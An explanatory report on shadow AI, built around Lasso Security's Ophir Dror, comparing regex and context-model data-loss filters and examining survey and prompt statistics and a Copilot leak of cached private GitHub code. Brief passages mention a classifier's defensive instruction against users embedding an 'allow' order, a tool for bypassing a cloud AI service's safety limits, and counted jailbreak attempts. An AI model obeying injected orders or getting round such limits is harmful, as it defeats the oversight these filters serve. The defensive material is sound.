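# Ophir Dror on shadow AI: employees' unapproved use of generative AI, from 2023 to 2026

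## Who Ophir Dror is and what shadow AI means

Ophir Dror is the chief product officer of Lasso Security, a Tel Aviv company that sells software to monitor and control how organisations use artificial intelligence. He co-founded it in 2023, some months after ChatGPT made generative AI (software that produces text, code or images in answer to a request) available to anyone with a browser. Employees quickly began using these tools, often without asking first. Shadow AI is the security industry's term for using AI tools for work without the approval or knowledge of the organisation's IT or security staff.

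Since 2024 Dror has argued that employees give company knowledge to outside AI services, that older security software cannot detect this, and that employers should monitor and guide the use while letting people keep the tools. Lasso sells software that does this monitoring and guiding, so his argument is also a case for buying its product and needs support from people who do not work for him.

### Career and company

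Dror came to the subject through security start-ups. He and Elad Schulman, now Lasso's chief executive, left a software company together to found Segasec, according to CTech's *The Wiz of GenAI security?*, a late-2024 profile of Schulman. Segasec worked on preventing phishing (fake sites and messages that trick people out of passwords), and the American security company Mimecast bought it in 2019 for $50 million. The Org's *Ophir Dror*, a career profile, lists him only as a product manager at Segasec. It also says he co-founded and ran Vinco, a start-up that worked on putting large language models, the systems underneath chatbots, into everyday operation. Vinco is probably the unnamed company in SANS Institute's *Ophir Dror*, a short biography, whose aim was "to manage and visualize human interactions with generative AI products". If so, Dror was already working on what people type into chatbots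 before Lasso existed.

Schulman recruited Dror, Lior Ziv and Yuval Abadi, all former colleagues, and the four founded Lasso in June 2023. Lasso Security's *Get to know Lasso* lists Ziv as chief technology officer and Abadi as chief operating officer. The Israeli army called Dror up for four months when war broke out that October, and again later. He was probably serving in late November, when Lasso came out of stealth with a $6 million seed round, its first outside funding. Entrée Capital, a venture firm, led the round and Samsung Next took part. Help Net Security's version of the announcement, *Lasso Security emerges from stealth and raises $6 million*, quotes only an investor, an adviser and Schulman, and already lists "Shadow AI Discovery" among the product's features.

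In September 2026 Lasso disclosed another $30 million in funding, in a round led by the investment firm ClearSky. That brought the total to more than $37 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lasso Security launches CPU-only AI guardrail, raises $30M* (2026). The company named BMW and the US Department of Homeland Security among its customers. It also reported revenue growth of more than 500% in twelve months but gave no revenue figure. At the end of 2024, CTech had put Lasso's sales at nearly $1 million, and the percentage is hard to interpret because growth from such a small base can look large.

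### What counts as shadow AI

The term "shadow AI" comes from "shadow IT", which means employees' use of applications that the IT department has not approved. The usual example is a sales team that keeps customer files in someone's private Dropbox. *What Is Shadow AI?*, a guide from the large security vendor Palo Alto Networks, treats shadow AI as a newer and more specific case of shadow IT. *The Real, Significant Threat of Shadow AI*, published in Communications of the ACM by a computing society rather than a vendor, makes the same distinction.

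Whether AI use counts as shadow AI depends on whether IT and security staff have approved it or know about it. An employee's chatbot can still count even if their direct manager knows about it and welcomes it. Employees can also use shadow AI without choosing to. Ben (2025), in Lasso's guide *What is Shadow AI?*, points out that software makers now build AI into writing assistants and analytics plug-ins and often switch it on by default, so an application that IT approved two years ago may have since gained an AI feature that IT has never looked at.

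Ben argues that shadow AI is also harder to find than shadow IT, because ordinary network tools usually detect shadow IT but often miss shadow AI, leaving it invisible without purpose-built tools. Lasso makes such tools, and the claim is too strong. Doug Ross, a technology executive at the consulting firm Capgemini, told Communications of the ACM that companies can learn which AI sites their staff visit from the monitoring software they already have. Both can be partly right, since a network log typically records that a laptop connected to a chatbot and how much data it sent, but not the words. Ross gives a harder case, in which a developer with a question takes out a phone and asks an unapproved site. If the phone is private and off the company's network, neither the network log nor an extension in the office browser will record anything.

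### One contract, two accounts

Suppose an employee has to read a long client contract before a meeting. The employee opens a chatbot in the browser, signs in to a free account with a private email address, pastes in the contract and asks for a summary. At a 2025 conference, Dror advised companies to check whatever they send to such systems, which would include this contract. CTech's *AI can go off track* quotes Dror as saying, "You should understand where it goes and what happens there."

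The browser encrypts the text and sends it to the provider's servers. Encryption prevents outsiders from reading the text, including the employer, unless the employer has software that decrypts the traffic or reads the text in the browser before it is sent. The servers decrypt the text so that the model can process it, and the summary comes back within seconds. The provider normally saves the whole exchange in the account's chat history, and may keep further copies in logs that its engineers use to trace faults and abuse. Deleting the chat does not necessarily delete those copies at once.

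Providers of consumer chatbots may later use conversations to train new models, depending on their terms and the user's settings. Ben writes that many tools do this, and that many employees skip the manual step needed to opt out. Ben also warns in the guide that the text could then reappear to other users. That is possible in principle, since researchers have got language models to repeat passages from their training data, but Ben cites no case of it happening to a company. A contract that appears once in an enormous set of training data is also much less likely to be repeated word for word than text that appears a thousand times.

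The more certain, though less dramatic, harm is that a client's confidential document now sits in an account the company cannot open, under terms it never agreed to. The employee can keep using the account in their next job. If the client asks for the text back, or invokes the right to erasure of personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the company may not know the copy exists.

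With a company account, the text of the contract travels the same way and the same model may process it, but the provider's terms are different. Business terms commonly bar the provider from training on the customer's material unless the customer agrees, limit how long the provider keeps it, and set out what the provider owes if something goes wrong. The company's administrators can typically see who has an account, close it when somebody leaves, and set rules for deletion. The text still leaves the company, however, and the provider can suffer a breach. A company account also does not help if the client has forbidden any sharing with third parties.

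### What a filter can recognise

Data loss prevention (DLP) is the standard software for stopping material from leaving a company. It inspects outgoing data, such as emails, uploads and files being copied to a memory stick, and blocks or flags whatever the company's policy forbids. To do this, it needs a way to recognise forbidden material.

Structured data, such as card numbers, identity numbers and bank account numbers, is easiest to recognise because it has a fixed form. A programmer can describe that form with a regular expression, or regex, a text pattern that software matches exactly. The regex `[0-9]{16}` matches sixteen digits in a row, the length of most payment card numbers, and `([0-9]{4} ?){4}` also allows a space after every fourth digit. Neither matches a number spelled out as "four, one, one, one". This is Schulman's favourite example; he told CTech that existing tools miss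 a card number typed into ChatGPT in words.

In the client contract, patterns of this kind would catch a bank account number on the last page but miss the clause that gives the client a 30% discount, which is very likely what a competitor would most want to read. Schulman's example shows a weakness of patterns more than of DLP as a whole, because DLP products also use other methods, such as keyword lists and digital fingerprints of documents that the company has registered beforehand. Dror uses the term "knowledge leakage" for confidential ideas, plans or designs leaving the company in ordinary language that no fixed pattern identifies.

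### How common it is

The usual evidence is survey answers, and most of the firms that run the surveys have something to sell to a worried employer.

Lenovo, which sells computers and IT services, found one of the lower rates of shadow AI. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reported that the company surveyed 6,000 full-time employees in twelve countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 workers, in December 2025 and January 2026. Between one-fifth and one-third of them used AI outside the IT department's governance, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data theft, surveyed 2,000 British and American employees and published the results in January 2026. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) led with the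 86% who used AI for work at least weekly, but BlackFog put the use of tools that employers had not sanctioned at 49%.

Cybernews, a publisher of security news and product reviews, surveyed 1,003 employed American adults in August 2025 and found that 59% used unapproved AI tools at work. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reported that the share was 93% among executives and senior managers, and MarketingProfs added that 57% said their direct manager knew of the unapproved tools and supported their use. The highest of these headline figures is 76%, from a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees by Resume Now, a careers platform, which HRD reported in *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*.

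Much of the spread may come from differences in the questions asked. Resume Now counted "personally sourced" tools, which an employer may not object to. Lenovo counted use outside the IT department's control, and only at large employers, where IT is more likely to have supplied AI tools. *Shadow AI* (2025), by the market research firm IDC, gives figures for Europe, the Middle East and Africa that do not measure approval. It reports that 39% of employees used free AI tools at work, 17% used tools they paid for themselves, and 23% used tools from their employer. One person can belong to more than one of these groups.

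A much-repeated figure of 90% comes from an MIT study covered by Fortune (2025). The study found that 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to language models, while employees at more than 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work. This is a share of companies, so it does not mean that 90% of employees used the tools. The researchers drew on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations and answers from 153 senior leaders, which is a small sample for a claim about business in general.

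Between a fifth and three-fifths of employees probably use unapproved AI for work, and the surveys do not support a much narrower estimate. The true share could be higher if people hide their use, or lower if online survey panels attract people who like new software. These percentages also do not measure leaks, because they count an employee who asks a private chatbot to shorten a lunch invitation the same as one who pastes in a contract.

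### What Lasso sells, and what Dror has said

Lasso has a direct commercial interest in shadow AI. Lasso Security's *Lasso for Employees* advertises a product that sits between staff and their chatbots, usually as a browser extension. It lists the AI tools in use, scans files before they go out, and masks or blocks whatever the company's policy forbids. A newer product page, Lasso Security's *AI Usage Control*, also covers AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks using other software) and on-the-spot coaching for employees. The marketing can be loose with evidence. The page for the employee product states that 80% of employees who use generative AI tools already bypass security policies, and credits a 2023 report by the security company Snyk whose title is about AI code in software development. A finding about programmers is weak evidence about employees in other jobs.

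Dror's own record is thin, consisting mostly of short quotations in the trade press and press releases, along with conference remarks, appearances in Lasso's webinars and one research post from 2025. According to Kowatek's *Copilot exposes private GitHub pages, some removed by Microsoft*, he wrote that post with his colleague Bar Lanyado about private code that Microsoft's Copilot assistant could still retrieve. Some of the press quotations also repeat. In September 2026 SiliconANGLE quoted Dror's complaint about the cost of having AI agents oversee other agents, and six days later Mitchell (2026), in *Lasso launches AI guardrail LEAP & raises USD $30m*, printed the same sentences, which almost certainly came from a company statement.

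Dror does not use the phrase "shadow AI" in any published remark found so far, though his colleagues use it freely. When Lasso launched a product for supervising agents in February 2026, Schulman called OpenClaw, an AI agent that employees had begun to adopt for themselves, "shadow AI with a broader blast radius". Help Net Security's *Lasso's Intent Deputy secures AI agents through real-time behavioral intent analysis* includes that remark and a statement from Dror about whether an agent's actions fit its authorised purpose. Gil Ben, not Dror, wrote Lasso's guide to shadow AI, including its claims about invisibility and training.

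The main source for Dror's views on employees and chatbots is a May 2024 trade-press article, SiliconANGLE's *Lasso Security brings contextual data protection to generative AI applications*. It quotes about a hundred words from him.

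## Dror's 2024 argument: company knowledge leaks in ordinary language

That article appeared on 22 May 2024, the day Lasso released what it called a custom policy wizard. The wizard turns a rule written in plain English into a filter on what people send to chatbots, and Dror's argument about knowledge leakage was the case for buying it. He gave more of the argument in Eddy's article for the trade site Security Boulevard, *Lasso Security Data Protection Tool Aimed at GenAI Applications*.

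Dror observes that people in every department now use language models, and in doing so share what the company knows with other firms and those firms' models, sometimes without meaning to. He holds that the serious losses are in unstructured text. His examples, in SiliconANGLE, were an employee sending the specifications of the next features, a designer sending the brief for a future model, and someone in finance sending a budget. Detection based on fixed patterns misses all three. Regexes, Dror said, "fail to catch 'near' or 'similar'". He told Eddy that once organizational data leaves the organization, "it is gone forever".

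Dror granted that structured data is still a concern, but offered no evidence that losing unstructured text is more serious. Which loss is worse probably depends on the business. A shoe company may well lose more from a leaked design than from a leaked phone list, while a hospital that leaks patient numbers faces regulators and lawsuits.

### Is it gone forever?

Providers publish what they do with conversations, so this step is fairly easy to check. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, an ordinary chat stays in the account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then removes it from view immediately and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, except for text it has already de-identified and separated from the account, or must keep for security or legal reasons. Temporary chats stay out of the user's history. OpenAI does not train on them while they remain temporary,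 but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

The legal exception applied in 2025, when a court order in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI required the company to keep conversations it would normally have erased. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI confirmed it was preserving deleted and temporary chats, which angered users who had believed that deleting a chat erased it.

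As is usual among providers, OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, while people with personal accounts choose in their settings whether it trains on theirs. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded a May 2026 revision of OpenAI's business terms that lets a workspace's administrators read, export and delete any conversation in it and decide how long to keep the data. The revision also lets OpenAI keep deleted conversations beyond 30 days where it reasonably needs them to prevent harm.

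So "gone forever" overstates how permanently the data is stored, at least in ChatGPT. It is more accurate about control, since the company cannot delete anything from an employee's private account. Deleting a chat also does not remove its text from a model already trained on it.

Dror added that a company has no "right to be forgotten". This is literally true, because the GDPR gives that right to individuals over their personal data, and a budget or a shoe sketch is not personal data. A company can have such a text deleted mainly through its contract with the provider, and with shadow AI it has no contract. This is a good argument for buying company accounts, and perhaps a weaker one for buying a filter.

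### What an employer can see

Lasso's product first identifies which AI tools people use, who uses them and for what, because a filter cannot act on a tool it does not detect. How much an employer can discover depends on where it installs the software.

A browser extension is a small program that the IT department installs in the office browser. It can read the text on a page before the browser encrypts it, and can often detect whether the employee has signed in with a private account. It cannot monitor desktop applications, coding tools that run outside the browser, or a second browser without the extension.

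A proxy is a server through which a company routes its computers' web traffic. It covers desktop programs as well as browsers and can list every site they contact. But to read the text being sent, it has to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, which requires the company to install its own certificate on each machine. Some applications will not connect if their traffic is decrypted this way.

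A gateway, as Lasso uses the word, stands in front of the AI applications that a company runs itself, such as a search tool for staff or a support chatbot, and checks requests and answers. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway PayPal built that serves more than 12,000 developers and holds the credentials for the outside models, so that the company's programs never hold them. This gives PayPal a good record of approved use, but a gateway can check only what people send through it, so it is a poor way to find shadow AI.

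None of these methods can detect the use of a private account on a home computer, just as they can't detect it on a private phone. AI features inside approved software are also hard to detect, because the employee's text goes to a vendor the company already trusts, and the vendor's servers pass it on to a model. The proxy records only a visit to an approved site. An extension may capture the text, but it has to be able to identify that particular text box as one that feeds a model.

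Older security products have also begun to address this problem since Dror said that "the existing security stack fails". Microsoft now lets customers of Purview, its data protection suite, warn or block employees who paste sensitive information into outside AI sites. The feature works in a browser on Windows computers that their employer has enrolled.

AI agents are harder to spot than chatbots, because many run as ordinary programs on the employee's computer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) compared detectors on 12 agents and 9 harmless workloads. A detector that matched known signatures flagged none of the agents. Another rule was based on suspicious behaviour, such as a program opening command prompts while holding encrypted connections. It caught 10 of the 12 agents but also flagged 4 of the 9 harmless workloads. On a real workstation, it flagged a popular code editor and the Windows desktop.

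Lasso Security measures its reach by the number of AI tools it covers. In March 2026 it said it covered more than 8,000, with "zero blind spots". Its figure for April 2025 was apparently higher, at over 12,000. The company may have changed how it counts, since a product of this kind would normally add tools over a year. Either way, the number of tools covered is a poor measure of how much of a company's AI use the software catches, and employees' use of AI on their phones is enough to rule out "zero blind spots".

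### From a sentence to a blocked message

Lasso calls the filtering contextual data protection. An administrator writes a short sentence in English saying what employees may not share. The wizard expands the sentence into a fuller policy and validates it. The administrator can then correct the result, add exceptions for unusual cases and test the rule against different uses. The rule then takes effect in every browser with the extension and every application behind the gateway.

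From then on, an AI model checks whether each message falls under the rule. If one does, Lasso usually blocks the session, and the employee has to write a new prompt. The administrator receives an alert and can investigate the entry in a management console.

Lasso's launch announcement does not explain how the model reaches its judgement, but a similar system with a published design suggests how it might work. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a filter for coding assistants built around a 106-line plain text file. The file lists the categories of sensitive content, the decision criteria and twelve worked examples. Each time a developer submits a message, the software sends it with the file to a language model, which answers allow, block or review and names the category. If no readable answer comes back within ten seconds, the software blocks the message. The file also instructs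 the model to treat the message only as material to classify, to stop users from getting a message through by including an order to allow it.

Besides blocking a message, PayPal's gateway can mask the sensitive words, or swap them for realistic false ones and restore the originals in the model's answer. This suits names and account numbers, but it would do little for a design brief, where the whole message is secret.

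### Shoes and salaries

In Eddy, Dror gives the example of a retailer whose head of security wants to stop designers from sharing images of future shoes or discussing their designs. Suppose the next shoe is code-named Heron. A security team without a context model might write the regex `(?i)\b(heron|unreleased)\b`, which matches either whole word, capitalized or not. The three messages below are invented, and the last column shows what a context model would probably do.

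| Message | Regex | Context model |
|---|---|---|
| "Our spring runner swaps the foam heel for cork. Suggest three slogans." | Allows it and misses the leak | Blocks it, because it describes a future shoe |
| "Write a caption for my photo of a grey heron." | Blocks it, a false alarm | Allows it |
| "Suggest slogans for our cork-heeled runner", sent the day after the launch | Allows it | May block it, a false alarm |

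The first message is an example of Dror's argument, and he is right about regexes here. The last one shows a limit of context, because nothing in the message reveals that the shoe is already in the shops. The model would need to know the launch date. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies the same problem in AI agents, which can break a rule by sharing a file that only the personnel department may see, even though nothing in the file's text marks it as restricted. Images are also a problem, because neither a regex nor a text-only model can read a sketch.

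The second example comes from SiliconANGLE. A company forbids its HR staff to discuss salaries with a chatbot, and Lasso's context model is meant to block discussion of the organisation's own wages, compensation and benefits while allowing general questions about pay. The obvious regex is `(?i)\bsalar(y|ies)\b`. It would block an HR officer's harmless question about payroll clerks in published salary surveys, which the context model should allow. The regex would also miss "Maya is on 84k and wants 95k, draft a polite refusal", which the context model should block, because the request doesn't contain the word "salary". Adding "pay" to the pattern would still miss that request and would also block a question about how to pay an invoice.

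A third message, "Is 84k fair for a payroll manager in Leeds?", is harder to classify. The officer may be checking the market or revealing a colleague's pay. The regex allows the message, and the context model's classification is a guess, as a human reader's would be.

### Does context beat patterns?

In the press release from Lasso Security (2024), Dror said that the wizard "marks the end of rule-based policies". In *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat*, a paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Davis (2026) similarly argues that most detection in company DLP products still relies on regexes or keywords. Davis sets out to test whether language models, large and small, can do better. The paper's abstract gives the hypothesis but no results, so figures on how well the models perform have to come from other tests.

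*PolicyGuard* comes closest to Lasso's method. Park and colleagues, who work at Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, tested their filter with its final policy file on 927 messages they had set aside. It stopped 355 of the 368 sensitive messages (96.5%) and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the harmless ones. With a one-line instruction in place of the policy file, the same model stopped only 60.1% of the sensitive messages. Results also depended on the model, since three others given the same file stopped 64.1%, 86.4% and 89.7%.

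These results support Dror's idea that a plain-language rule can work as a filter, but they probably overstate how well it works. The researchers generated messages from templates, and much of the confidential business material carried a marking such as "internal only". An employee who pastes in next year's budget usually doesn't include such a marking.

Regexes do badly on the material Dror worries about. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, ran 48 regexes over 1,000 synthetic documents, and they identified none of the 100 confidential ones. This result is weaker evidence against regexes than it seems, because the patterns covered things like card numbers, access keys and known attack strings. Some of the confidential documents were of a kind that carries a "top secret" marking, which a simple keyword search could have found.

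The same test counts against using a general chatbot model in a filter. The regexes wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe documents, while four commercial models, all since superseded, wrongly flagged between 22% and 63%. A model that Dobrovolskyi trained for the task wrongly flagged 2%. Specialised training seems to have made the difference, and Lasso says it builds its own models.

*Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (Telkamp and Hulsebos, 2025) tested models that detect sensitive data in tables. One model first identified columns that might hold personal data, then used the whole table to classify them as sensitive or not. It found 94% of the sensitive columns, against 63% for Google's DLP service, and more of its alerts were correct (73% against 53%). On humanitarian data, the models flagged far too much until the researchers gave them the written rules of the country concerned.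 This again favours rules specific to the organisation, though table columns are very different from chat messages.

*SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst result for detection that uses context. The system combines regexes with a model that reads names in context and a map of the company's internal terms. On invented business scenarios, it caught 68.2% of the unsafe messages, exactly as many as regexes alone. It also wrongly flagged 78.6% of the safe ones, against 50% for the regexes. A list of forbidden keywords caught every unsafe message and also wrongly flagged 50% of the safe ones. The percentages imply a test of about fifty messages, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The system's false alarms arose because it flagged internal project names even where the employee had mentioned them harmlessly.

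Desai and colleagues also tested their system with parts removed. It caught 70% of messages containing personal data when it used pattern matching and 15% when it didn't. PayPal also runs pattern rules alongside a context model, and Sasidharan and colleagues write that the combination reduces exposure but doesn't guarantee that nothing sensitive gets out. Dror's "no more patterns" therefore goes too far. A regex finds a card number almost instantly, with little compute and in the same way every time, and a company gains nothing by giving that up. For loosely worded knowledge, the evidence mostly favours using context, provided that someone has written a good rule and tuned the model.

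Lasso Security's own advertised figures are 99.8% accuracy "across content, context, and intent detections" and under 50 milliseconds per judgement. *PolicyGuard*'s median was 669 milliseconds. Accuracy can be misleading here because most messages are harmless. Suppose employees send 10,000 messages, of which 1% are sensitive. A filter that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. A filter with *PolicyGuard*'s error rates would stop about 97 of the 100 sensitive messages and wrongly flag 297 of the other 9,900, so three alerts in four would be false. If 13% of messages were sensitive, the share reported in Lasso's own research, about one alert in six would be false. A buyer needs to know the share of messages that are sensitive, how many of those the filter misses and how many harmless messages it flags, none of which can be worked out from a single accuracy figure.

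### Reading every prompt

A filter that checks every message employees send to a chatbot also scans the private things they type at work, such as a question about a medical symptom, a draft resignation letter, or a complaint about a manager. An employer that installs such a filter is monitoring its staff. When the filter raises an alert, an administrator may read the message too, and if the software stores the flagged text, the company has created a new collection of its most sensitive material.

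European law allows this only within limits. Under the GDPR, an employer needs a lawful basis for monitoring, and consent rarely provides one because employees cannot easily refuse. Employers therefore tend to rely on their legitimate interests, which they must weigh against employees' privacy. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an engineer whose employer had read his messages on a work chat account and then dismissed him. The judges considered whether the company had warned him beforehand, how much it had read, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. American law is generally more permissive, though some states, including New York, require employers to give notice of electronic monitoring.

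Dror has described the monitoring as a benefit to employers. At the 2025 conference, CTech quoted him as calling Lasso a layer of security and trust that "sits in the middle" and lets management be sure that people use AI as intended. An employee could reasonably object to that oversight. In his remarks to Eddy, Dror stressed that people can keep using their tools, which benefits staff but does not answer a complaint about privacy.

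In *Enterprise AI Governance for Modern Enterprises Seeking Visibility, Control & Compliance* (2026), Dror's co-founder Yuval Abadi lists several duties that the GDPR imposes on companies using AI. They must have a lawful basis and a declared purpose for processing personal data, process no more of it than necessary, be open about how they use it, and answer requests to see, correct or delete it. Abadi presents these duties as reasons to monitor what goes into and out of AI tools. They also apply to the monitoring records, since a log of what a named employee typed is personal data too. An employer could reduce the intrusion by storing only flagged messages, deleting them after a few weeks and restricting who may open them. Abadi recommends continuous monitoring of all AI activity and "immutable logging" of what users do, but a log that nobody can alter is hard to reconcile with an employee's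 request for deletion.

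## Evidence from 2025: exposed code in Copilot and sensitive data in prompts

Dror supported his 2024 argument with examples but no counts. In 2025 Lasso published two sets of figures, one from Dror and Bar Lanyado's study of Microsoft's Copilot and the other on what employees type into chatbots.

### Lasso finds its own code

The Copilot study began in August 2024 with a LinkedIn post claiming that OpenAI was training on, and exposing, private GitHub repositories. GitHub is a site where programmers store and share code, and a repository is a project's folder of code. According to Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025), the team tried to open the repository in question and got a "not found" error, but Microsoft's search engine Bing still listed its pages, so it must have been public at some point. ChatGPT, which used Bing for its web searches, could not reach the code and produced hypothetical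 content based on the repository's name.

Lasso then searched Bing for its own repositories and found one that its staff had briefly left public by mistake before making it private again. ChatGPT sometimes indicated that the repository existed but gave none of its contents, while Copilot returned data from it.

The likely explanation is Bing's cache. Bing stores copies of the public pages it visits, and until late 2024 anyone could open a copy by clicking a small arrow beside a search result. When an owner makes a repository private, GitHub stops showing the page, but Bing's copy can remain. Copilot apparently looked up that copy and used it to write an answer. If so, the leak didn't require a model trained on the code, and deleting the copy would remove the source of the leak.

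To find out how common this was, the team used a public archive of GitHub activity to list repositories that had been public at any time in 2024 and belonged to a GitHub organisation, a shared account for a team or company. It requested each repository from GitHub, kept those that returned "not found", and searched Bing for stored pages from them. It then scanned those pages for access keys and the names of internal software packages.

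The team recovered material from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, among them Microsoft, Google, IBM and PayPal. The material contained more than 300 keys, tokens and other secrets for services such as GitHub and OpenAI. The team also found over 100 internal packages vulnerable to dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a malicious package under the same name as a company's internal one. The company's software may then download the malicious package instead.

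These totals count repositories with pages in Bing's storage, and Lasso does not report asking Copilot for each of them. A "not found" error can also mean that a repository was deleted, and some deleted repositories were meant to be public. Anyone can open a GitHub organisation for free, so the figure of 16,290 organisations is not a count of companies. Lasso's press release (2025) refers to "entire confidential archives", but the method recovers only the pages that Bing stored. The 300 secrets are probably the most serious finding. If each came from a different repository, about 1.5% of the repositories contained one.

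### Microsoft's reply and Dror's advice

Lasso notified Microsoft in November 2024. Microsoft classified the problem as low severity and called storing the pages acceptable. According to Lasso's research post, within two weeks Microsoft had removed the links to stored pages and closed the web address that held them. The press release dates the restriction to January 2025.

Microsoft announced the removal of the links on 11 December 2024. Its stated reason, according to Neowin's *Microsoft follows Google's footsteps, removes cache links from Bing search results* (2024), was that many modern pages do not display well as stored copies. Search Engine Land's *Bing Search tests removing cache link* had reported a trial a couple of months after Google dropped its own links in February 2024, well before Lasso's complaint. Removing the links was therefore at least partly an existing plan, though closing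 the address may have been a response to Lasso.

Neither change stopped Copilot from returning code from a repository that was no longer on GitHub, as Lasso found in a test on 14 January 2025. The repository held a tool for getting around the safety limits on Microsoft's cloud AI service, and Microsoft was suing the people behind it. CTech's *Microsoft Copilot flaw exposes thousands of private GitHub repositories* described the January restriction as "effectively mitigating further exposure", which Lasso's test contradicts.

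Dror advised affected companies to rotate or revoke their keys, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot*. This is sound advice, because once a service stops accepting a key, every copy is useless. A company cannot revoke a leaked design or budget, the kind of knowledge that worried Dror in 2024.

In the press release, Dror said companies must assume that search engines and language models can take in any data that leaves their network, "even if public only momentarily", and make it "permanently accessible". That assumption is prudent, but "permanently" is too strong, because people can ask Bing to remove outdated copies of pages, according to Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results*. However, the owner has to know that the copy exists, and a request to Bing doesn't affect copies that strangers downloaded while the code was public.

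The study is good evidence that data can persist in an AI tool after its owner has withdrawn it, but poor evidence about shadow AI, because the leak began when somebody published a repository by mistake. Neither a ban on chatbots nor software that monitors prompts would have prevented the leak, since the code reached Bing from a public web page. Lasso's post ends with the more basic advice to check that repositories are private and keep keys out of them, which would have helped.

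### Thirteen per cent of prompts

Lasso's other figure is about employees directly. In April 2025 Lasso (2025) reported that 13% of the prompts employees sent to chatbots carried security or compliance risks. The data ran from December 2023 to February 2025. The headline says that these prompts contained "sensitive organizational data", which is a narrower claim, because one of the categories is violent, explicit or hateful content. That category made up 0.2% of prompts. For each of the other three, Lasso gives two percentages:

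| Category | Share of all prompts | Lasso's second percentage | Share of all prompts divided by 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and access tokens | 4% | 30% | 31% |
| Network information | 5% | 38% | 38% |
| Personal and payment data | 1.4% | 11.2% | 11% |

Lasso presents the second percentage as the share of each category's prompts that were risky. For example, it says that 30% of the prompts in the code category included credentials, secrets or proprietary code. But the last two columns nearly match in all three rows, which suggests that the second percentage is the category's share of all flagged prompts and that the page describes it incorrectly. Lasso may have calculated the figures some other way.

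If Lasso's wording is right, the clearly risky prompts in these three categories come to only about 3.3% of the total (30% of 4%, plus 38% of 5%, plus 11.2% of 1.4%). If the inference is right, the 13% stands, but it is unknown how many of the flagged prompts were dangerous. The four categories add up to only 10.6%. Attempts to make a chatbot ignore its rules add 0.3%, which leaves about two percentage points unexplained.

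Lasso does not disclose how many prompts it examined, which customers they came from, or what it counted as a risk. It had just come out of stealth when the data began, so the early prompts probably came from few customers. A single software company among them could have raised the share for code considerably.

The categories also fit Dror's 2024 argument badly. The largest is network information, meaning internal web addresses and the numbers that identify machines on a network. A regex can find most of these, as well as email addresses and card numbers. No category covers plans, budgets or product designs. Lasso may have counted some of them in other categories or not looked for them, but its best-known statistic provides almost no information about knowledge leakage.

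### Why the counts differ

Harmonic Security, which also sells a browser extension that monitors prompts, has published lower rates. THE Journal's *1 in 10 AI Prompts Could Expose Sensitive Data* reported the company's figure for the last quarter of 2024 as 8.5%. Harmonic Security's *22% of All Files and 4.37% of Prompts Submitted to GenAI tools* based the rates in its title on a sample of 20,000 files and a million prompts from April to June 2025. For all of 2025, the company's *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026) found 579,113 sensitive items in 22,458,240 prompts and uploads, or 2.6%.

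The two studies covered different tools, so the lower rate in 2025 does not necessarily mean that employees became three times as careful. The late-2024 study looked at general assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot, while the 2025 study covered 665 tools, including translation and design software. Translation tools received 4.1 million of the prompts, and only 0.3% of those were sensitive. For design tools the rate was 0.06%. Without these two groups, the overall rate rises from 2.6% to about 3.5%. Watson (2026), in *ChatGPT drives bulk of enterprise generative AI data risk*, reports that ChatGPT had 43.9% of the prompts and 71.2% of the exposures, so about 4.2% of ChatGPT prompts were sensitive. That is close to the rate for spring 2025 but half the rate for late 2024.

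Harmonic may also have changed what it looks for. In late 2024, code made up 5.6% of the sensitive prompts and customer data 45.8%. In 2025, code was the largest category, at about 30%. Changes in employees' behaviour, new customers or a new classifier could each explain some of the difference.

The threshold for "sensitive" can matter even more. Check Point, a security vendor, found that one prompt in 44 (2.3%) carried a high risk of leaking data in October 2025, according to BetaNews' *One in 44 GenAI prompts risks a data leak*. Another 19% contained potentially sensitive information, so the reported share could be 2% or 21%, depending on the threshold.

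Other firms count different things. SC Media's *Almost a quarter of the files workers upload to AI* cites research by the security company Cyberhaven, which found that up to 27.4% of the data employees send to chatbots is sensitive. This is a share of data, so one long confidential document can outweigh hundreds of short questions. LayerX, another browser security company, counts how often employees paste something into an AI tool. eSecurity Planet's *77% of Employees Leak Data via ChatGPT, Report Finds* reports that more than half of these pastes included corporate information. A high rate is unsurprising, because people seldom paste text they could type in a few seconds.

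False alarms also raise the reported rates. A vendor whose detector had *PolicyGuard*'s error rates, and who counted every alert as a sensitive prompt, would announce a rate of 3.9% when the true rate was 1%. None of these announcements includes a false alarm rate.

Harmonic's breakdown for 2025 supports Dror on this point, since more than half of the sensitive items it flagged were the kind of business knowledge he had described. Legal discussion, mergers and acquisitions, and settlements made up 38.5%, and financial projections, investment portfolios and sales pipelines another 16.6%. Access credentials accounted for about 1%. Harmonic has the same commercial reason as Lasso to find such material, but its figures are much better evidence for Dror's argument than Lasso's.

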